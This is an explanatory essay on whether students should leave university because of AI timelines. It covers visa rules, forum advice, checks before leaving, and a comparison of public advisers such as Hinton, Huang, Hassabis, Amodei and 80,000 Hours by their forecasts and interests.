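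For foreign students, a break can mean leaving the country. Under long-standing US rules, a student on an F-1 visa who withdraws with the university's permission has 15 days to leave, so they can't stay to work for an AI safety organisation during the break. Students who are away for more than five months usually need a new immigration record, and then another full academic year before they can work off campus as part of their training.

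Finishing a degree gives foreign students more options. Those who graduate in the United States can normally work there for a year, or three years if they studied a science or technology subject. The H-1B work visa requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. In Britain, a student visa holder who interrupts a course for more than 60 days will usually have to leave the country. An EU citizen studying in another EU country has far more freedom to stop, work and start again.

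Jurkovic suggests that people reluctant to move to Washington or the San Francisco Bay Area treat 2027 and 2028 as a long work trip. For an American student with two years of leave, this is a sensible way to think about a job offer. He adds that people who think they will probably die within a year may prefer to spend that time with those they love.

### The replies to the first-year student

The 19-year-old mathematics student who asked *Should i drop uni, because of AI?* had no offer from an AI safety organisation or an employer in the trades.

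One respondent had left university because of AI but advised the student not to. The respondent had already completed a bachelor's degree and left during a master's to help with AI risk, not to have a better life. This explains why the respondent didn't regret leaving but still thought the student should stay. The student would have left without the bachelor's degree that most employers ask for.

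The writer mainly argued that because the student cared most about personal wellbeing, they needed to be ready for slow AI progress as well as fast. Manual work might not be safe either, if untrained people could do it with instructions from AI glasses. The writer also pointed out that many universities let students take a break to travel or switch subjects after the first year, and have advisers who know the rules. The student could move to a subject they enjoyed more, or to one closer to AI safety.

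The same reply says that anyone who wanted to leave for other reasons should go ahead, because a first-year student has the least sunk cost. Money already spent is no reason to stay, but the time remaining does matter. A first-year student who leaves saves more than a third-year student, who has less of the course still to pay for. The writer also feared that students who left because of *AI 2027* and regretted it would cause a scandal for people worried about AI. That may be true, but it isn't a reason for this student to stay.

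Another reply separated two questions the student had combined: whether to enter a trade, and whether to leave university now to do it. Someone interested in plumbing can still finish the year while looking for an apprenticeship. Because trade training has waiting lists, this is probably the most useful advice in the thread.

Several people thought the student was looking at university too narrowly. One said that if they were starting again, they would study psychology and computer science, plus mathematics and statistics because those are hard to learn alone. Another recommended using the time to learn enjoyable subjects and grow as a person, and thought this would be worthwhile whether AI failed, needed human partners or replaced all paid work. Neither suggestion helps much if the student still dislikes the course.

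One person disagreed with the other replies and saw a lot of merit in leaving, but only for an opportunity the student would be happy with. This condition is close to Jurkovic's test, but applies to any good job, not just AI safety work.

If the student stayed, they are now in their final year. Even at a 20% yearly automation hazard, finishing would need to raise their pay by only 26% to be worthwhile. Leaving now would therefore make much less sense than it did then, though staying may still have been the wrong choice, because the student may have spent two unhappy years there.

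In *How do I plan my life*, a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 feared that the chance to influence AI would be gone after college, whereas the student had expected problems like malaria and climate change to still be there. In reply, a doctoral student advised almost everyone without an excellent alternative to stay in college, arguing that a degree may become more valuable for telling applicants apart as AI makes it easier to do well on employers' tests.

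### Checks before leaving

A student who still wants to leave can work through five checks in order.

1. Get an offer in writing, with a start date, the pay and the length of the contract. This can be a job, a fellowship or an apprenticeship. Anyone without one should usually keep studying and applying. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, another post by Jurkovic, advises people who plan to do one thing in order to do another later to try the second thing now. A student can do that by applying this week, without leaving first.

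2. Secure the right to return. The university should confirm how long it will hold the place, whether credits expire, and when the student must say they are coming back. Finishing the current term first usually protects the credits and avoids a bill for returned aid. If the employer might extend the contract, the leave should be long enough to cover it.

3. Work out the money. The student needs enough for the gap before the first payment and a few months after the contract ends, plus any loan repayments that start during the leave. Someone whose family can't help needs larger savings than someone who can move back home.

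4. Check immigration status before telling the university anything final. Foreign students should ask the international office whether they can remain in the country, work for this employer and return to the course. If the answer to any of these is no, even an excellent offer may be impossible to accept, unless the employer can sponsor another visa or hire them abroad.

5. Set a date to review the decision, well before the right to return expires. The student should write down in advance what would make them go back, such as having no new contract by March. The Atlanta student set a deadline too, and expected to decide by the end of the autumn semester. Without one, each new forecast can reopen the question. When Jurkovic wrote his post on three-year timelines, his median for AGI was 2027. In February 2026 it was the end of 2029, and by 17 November, after METR's report on Anthropic, it was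 back to around the end of 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress. A student who followed each change would have left, gone back and left again in about two years.

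## How public advice differs and how to judge it

A school-leaver looking for advice can find a Nobel laureate recommending plumbing, a chip company's chief executive recommending electrical work, and a careers charity recommending work on AI risk. They disagree partly because they expect different futures, have different audiences in mind and, in some cases, need the workers they are calling for.

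### Researchers and executives

Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for research that led to today's AI. On a podcast released on 16 June 2025, he said AI would take a long time to match people at physical work, so "a good bet would be to be a plumber" (NDTV, *Geoffrey Hinton, Godfather of AI, warns these jobs will vanish*). He thought employers would soon stop needing paralegals, though he stressed how hard it is to predict AI with confidence (Legal Cheek, *Godfather of AI thinks tech won’t hurt plumbers*, 2025). He also expected health care jobs to last, because people want almost unlimited amounts of care (Burleigh, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says this sector will be safe*, 2025). If AI made doctors five times as efficient, he said, everyone could have five times as much care for the same price.

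Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's risks, according to Fortune, so he gains less from his advice than most people in the field, but that doesn't make him a reliable guide to jobs. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. In 2025 American hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, a record. Hinton has since said that he meant only the reading of scans and got the timing wrong. Had he applied his newer argument about health care in 2016, he would have seen that faster scan-reading might lead to more scans instead of fewer radiologists.

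Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in AI data centres. On 10 May 2026 he told electricians, plumbers and builders "this is your time" (Bove, 2026, *Jensen Huang's message to electricians and plumbers*), in a speech to new graduates of Carnegie Mellon University, few of whom could use this advice. Asked in 2025 what he would study if he were 20 again, he leaned towards the physical sciences over software (Fortune, 2025), which would mean going to university.

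Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, needs tradespeople to build the data centres that use its chips. PC Gamer's *Job losses might be likely due to AI* quotes his estimate that the industry will need hundreds of thousands of electricians, plumbers and carpenters, and notes that Nvidia was making almost ten times as much from AI as from gaming. Huang also said that the skilled crafts would have to keep doubling every year. If the number of electricians in the United States, roughly 840,000, grew at that rate, it would exceed the country's entire workforce within eight years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by about 9% in ten years.

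Bove's figures partly support Huang, since demand for electricians in job advertisements rose by 18% in three years. But an electrician can still have little work in a given year, even during a national shortage. Data-centre construction slowed in 2025 for the first time since 2020, as developers waited for permits and power.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would tell undergraduates to get "really, unbelievably proficient" with AI tools, according to the World Economic Forum's *3 messages to young people from leaders at Davos* (2026). He thinks older subjects still matter, and says in The Decoder's *Demis Hassabis urges people to keep studying coding and science* that people who understand mathematics and programming will be better prepared for the next ten years.

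Hassabis went further in a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June. He expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year, and urged humanities students to work on the economic and philosophical questions it would raise. He also said AI could make students almost "super powered" for at least the next ten years. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile because he uses AGI to mean AI with all human cognitive abilities, so from about 2030 an employer might be able to use the AI without the graduate.

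Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave similar advice in March 2025, when he told the newsletter Stratechery that students should get very good at using AI tools. He compared this with learning to code when he left school. In September 2024 he had written that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which would be late 2032 if "a few" means three.

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, repeated his prediction that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs*. On CNN in May 2025, he advised the public to learn to use AI and follow where it is heading, so as not to be caught unawares. That is sensible, but it offers little help to someone choosing a four-year course.

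Some of Amodei's forecasts are easy to check. In the same Davos conversation, transcribed by the World Economic Forum, he said that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within 6 to 12 months. That period ends in January 2027, well before the next autumn term. His forecast for entry-level jobs covers a longer period. In the ADP payroll data, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% by June 2026, far less than the half in his forecast.

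Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell the tools their leaders tell students to master. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that some of his peers were far too certain in public, and suggested they might have other motives, such as raising money. Companies can use warnings about lost jobs to advertise how capable their products are, though such warnings can also bring regulation and public anger. These commercial interests are a reason to look for other evidence, but they don't show that the forecasts are wrong.

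### Writers who expect large changes

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger whose November forecast appears earlier, published *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* in March 2023. He took the risk of human extinction very seriously, but he told readers to keep saving for retirement, to have children if they wanted them, and not to run up large debts they assumed they would never have to repay. In general, he advised against choices that would ruin a person's life if the world stayed fairly normal.

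More than three years later, anyone who followed this advice has lost little. Someone who had spent their savings in 2023 would now be poorer and still need a job. Zvi's forecasts have become much more urgent since then, but he still thinks a plan needs a fallback.

Avital Balwit wrote *My Last Five Years of Work* for the magazine Palladium in 2024, when she was 25 and worked for Amodei at Anthropic. She thought she might have only three to five years of employment left. Most of the essay is about whether people can live well without jobs, so it is more useful for thinking about life after automation than for comparing courses. She chose to keep working at one of the companies she expected to bring about that automation, an option few school-leavers have.

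According to BlueDot Impact's *Planning a career in the age of A(G)I*, Luke Drago's *Now is the Time for Moonshots* advises college students to turn down traditional prestige careers because AI may transform the world. A good argument for this is that trainee lawyers and consultants work long hours for years in the hope of a senior post, but firms may need fewer trainees and promote fewer of them if AI takes over the junior work first.

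An ambitious project can still fail after a student turns down a law firm to pursue it, so Drago's advice suits a student who has a good idea, some savings and a way back to ordinary work. Before Drago quit his job to work on how people can stay relevant after AGI, he designed a course on the economics of AI for BlueDot, which trains people for AI safety careers.

### Counsellors and sceptical economists

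School counsellors usually start with a pupil's interests, grades and finances. They then look up entry requirements, pay and official job projections, which in the United States assume that technology changes employment gradually. They rarely have time to study AI forecasts. The average American counsellor was responsible for about 375 pupils in 2023–24, while the counsellors' professional association recommends 250.

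University careers offices help students find internships, improve their CVs and prepare for interviews. In England, the regulator expects at least 60% of a university's full-time first-degree graduates to go on to professional work, further study or another good outcome. Careers staff therefore have a strong reason to help students find a first job, but the university has little reason to want a fee-paying student to leave.

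Jim Farley, the head of Ford, complains that the whole education system steers young people towards four-year degrees, according to Fortune (2026). He also has an interest in saying so, because Ford needs mechanics and factory workers. Counsellors are still the best people to ask about details that famous advisers don't mention, such as local apprenticeship deadlines, grants and which courses will accept a pupil's grades.

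*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, gives a reason to take the gradual projections seriously. Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks, weighted by their value. Another study suggested that firms could profitably automate around 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He calculated that this would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% over the decade. A student who believed this would choose a career on ordinary grounds, such as pay and interest.

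Acemoglu took his inputs from studies of AI in 2023 or earlier, and present systems can do much longer tasks, so his figure could be far too low even if he is right that firms adopt technology slowly. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he is always astonished when economists ask where AI's effects are in GDP. But so far, people who expected little effect on total employment have mostly been right.

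People who doubt that AI will bring rapid change sometimes support the same policies as people who expect it. According to BlueDot, Acemoglu endorsed the economics section of an AI policy platform that Drago had helped write.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also used to research many careers unrelated to AI. In March 2025 it announced it would concentrate on AGI. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three main reasons: AGI might arrive soon, people could still influence it before laws and norms were fixed, and the charity was well placed to help more people do so. It kept its older guides online but planned to do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It admitted it was "taking a bet" that might fail.

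One reader, Rocky, was excited by the new work but wanted 80,000 Hours to launch it under a different name. She argued that the charity had spent thirteen years earning trust as a source of advice on many causes, and that smaller projects couldn't soon replace it. She thought people who might have worked on pandemics or nuclear weapons would find it harder to get started. She added that if transformative AI was only five years away, the world needed experts on those dangers to be doing their best work now.

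80,000 Hours replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that it had considered a separate website and might still create one. But it said it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site, which didn't reflect how urgent it thought AI was. It also conceded that it might lose some of its usual audience, and that this could even reduce its influence on AI.

Rocky's objection is strong for students who want to work on something other than AI. The old guides may still be good, but they will become outdated, so it helps to check when they were last revised. The charity refers these students to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. Its change is easier to defend for students who already want to work on AI, since they now get newer research and more vacancies.

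The charity originally based its decision on the view that AGI by 2030 was plausible. After January 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gave neither period a probability above 50%. It kept the strategy, which suggests that its case for working on AI doesn't depend on the earliest dates. But a student who had left university in 2025 because of the original wording would have had less reason to leave a year later.

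80,000 Hours also recruits for the field it recommends. It looks for candidates on behalf of employers, advises people individually and runs a job board with about a thousand vacancies. Donors fund this work and its staff of more than 50, Benjamin Todd said in the Super Data Science Podcast's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026). Its largest donor has long been Coefficient Giving, which also funds many AI safety organisations. Students therefore get free advice from people who know the employers well but also want those employers to find staff.

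Todd's book *80,000 Hours*, published by Penguin in May 2026, brings this advice to a wider audience. It updates a guide he wrote ten years earlier, adding chapters on AI risks, career decisions and the skills that AI will make more valuable. In *I'm publishing a book*, Todd says that the earlier edition's advice to work on AI risk and pandemics "aged well", and that people who followed it now lead those fields.

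The advice on AI looks good in hindsight, but Todd's evidence is about the people who succeeded, not those who prepared for the same careers and never found a job. The charity had also presented Sam Bankman-Fried as a model of earning money to give it away. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

The table compares the advisers by what they assume and what they might gain.

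| Adviser | Advice | Timeline assumed | Intended beneficiary | What the adviser may gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Plumbing is a good bet | Manual work outlasts office work by a long time | The worker | Public attention, but no product to sell |
| Huang | Learn a skilled trade | Years of building; no AGI date | Tradespeople and American industry | More data centres to buy Nvidia's chips |
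| Hassabis | Master AI tools, and keep learning mathematics and coding | AGI around 2030 | Students and society | Users for Google's AI |
| Altman | Master AI tools | Superintelligence perhaps in the early 2030s | Students | Users for OpenAI's products |
| Amodei | Learn to use AI and follow its progress | Half of entry-level office jobs gone in one to five years | Workers generally | Customers and influence for Anthropic |
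| Zvi | Keep a plan that works in a normal future | Very uncertain in 2023, much shorter now | The reader | Newsletter subscribers |
| Balwit | Think about life without a job | Three to five years from 2024 | Workers like herself | Worked for Anthropic |
| Drago | Skip prestige careers and try something ambitious | Transformative AI early in a career | Students and society | Support for his own work on life after AGI |
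| Counsellors and careers offices | Match a course to interests and grades, and get work experience | Gradual change | The student | Good results for the school; fees for the university |
| Acemoglu | None directly | About 5% of tasks automated in ten years | The public | Academic reputation |
| 80,000 Hours | Work on AI risk if it suits you | AGI more likely in 2030–35 than before 2030 | Everyone | Recruits for the field it supports |

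### Four tests for advice

**Does the advice still hold if AGI arrives later than forecast?** Someone who would leave university because they expect AGI in 2028 can ask whether they would still be glad they left if it came in 2036. They could easily be glad if they had left for a paid apprenticeship, but would not be if they had left to spend two years travelling on borrowed money.

Ten years may also be too short for a four-year degree to pay off. In the earlier example, a four-year degree that raised pay by 70% took almost seven years of work after graduation to break even. If automation came ten years after enrolment, the graduate would have only six years of work, and would end up worse off than without the degree by about a third of a year's untrained pay. A three-year degree with the same premium would pay off comfortably. So "go to university, AGI is ten years away" is good financial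 advice in much of Europe, where degrees often take three years, but doubtful in the United States, where they usually take four, even before counting fees.

**Is the advice meant for an average or an exceptional student?** Todd told the economist Russ Roberts that over half of students from top universities go into law, consulting, finance or big technology companies. Drago's warning about prestige careers suits those students, but it matters less to someone choosing between a local college and a warehouse job, who is very unlikely to join a consultancy anyway.

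Successful people also tend to recommend whatever they did. In their recorded conversation (Hoover Institution, 2026), Roberts points out that people who followed their passion and succeeded get to tell others about it, while those who failed are rarely heard. Todd agrees that much careers advice is just stories of successful people. A student can correct for this by asking a programme or employer what happened to everyone who started, including those who left.

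**Who loses if the advice is wrong?** If the data-centre boom ends in 2029, Nvidia will already have been paid for the chips it has sold, while an electrician partway through training may have to find another employer. If AI replaces graduates in 2030, universities will keep the fees those graduates paid. Parents, however, may have to house an unemployed child. That risk can make them more careful than a public figure, but it can also make them too afraid of any unfamiliar choice.

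The harm from bad advice also depends on how easily the student can reverse the decision. Taking an unhelpful evening course wastes a few weeks, while giving up a visa could keep the student out of a country for years.

**Has the adviser's earlier advice held up?** Hinton's forecast about radiologists is a useful warning, while Zvi's 2023 advice has held up well so far. But one or two cases are too few to tell skill from luck, and it is easy to credit advice with results that would have happened anyway.

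Todd gave Roberts the example of Scared Straight, an American programme that took young offenders into prisons to frighten them out of crime. They committed fewer crimes afterwards, but similar young people who never took part improved even more, so the visits had probably made things worse. Similarly, a careers adviser who reports thousands of successful clients would need to show how similar people did without the advice.

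### "Learn to code" and "learn to use AI"

In 2013 the non-profit Code.org began a campaign to get every pupil to try programming, with a video that featured Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Large technology companies helped pay for the campaign. The number of computing degrees American universities awarded each year rose from about 51,000 to over 110,000 in the following decade.

The advice passed the ten-year test for those who took it early. Someone who began a computer science degree in 2013 had more than five years of work experience when ChatGPT came out, while someone who began in 2021 graduated just as employers were hiring fewer juniors. In early 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported 6.1% unemployment among recent computer science graduates, one of the higher rates for any subject. But their typical early-career pay was about $80,000, among the highest, so even those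 who took the advice late mostly did better than news coverage suggested.

Learning to code worked much less well as advice for everyone. In West Virginia, a project called Mined Minds offered coding lessons to people who had lost work as the coal industry declined. Some trainees later sued, saying it had promised them jobs that never came. Technology companies gained from a larger supply of programmers regardless of how each programmer fared, while students and their families paid for the training.

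The people who gave this advice now disagree. In February 2024 Huang told a summit in Dubai that children no longer needed to learn programming, because computers would understand ordinary language. Hassabis still recommends learning to program. On balance, "learn to code" was good advice for a young person in 2013 who liked programming and could take a full degree, and poor advice for someone in 2019 who gave up a wage for a short course that no employer backed.

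Altman's comparison suggests that "get very good at AI tools" is the natural successor to "learn to code". But particular techniques for using these tools are unlikely to last ten years. In 2023, newspapers reported salaries of up to $335,000 for people who wrote instructions for AI models. Two years later, few companies were hiring for that job alone, partly because newer models worked well with plain requests. Knowing how to check an AI's work should remain useful for longer, at least until employers stop needing a person to do it.

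The main strength of this advice is that an average student can follow it. That also limits its benefit, because a skill every applicant has doesn't help any of them stand out. Todd suggests staying a few months ahead of other people in adopting AI, but by definition most people can't.

A student who follows advice to use AI tools risks little money, but could learn less. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than pupils without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. A first-year student who lets AI do the programming exercises may become quick with the tool but unable to tell when it is wrong.

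Altman and Hassabis profit if students follow this advice, but it is still reasonably sound, as long as students also learn to do the work themselves. Its main weakness is that it doesn't help anyone choose between university, a trade and AI safety work, because an undergraduate, an apprentice and a fellowship applicant can all follow it equally well.
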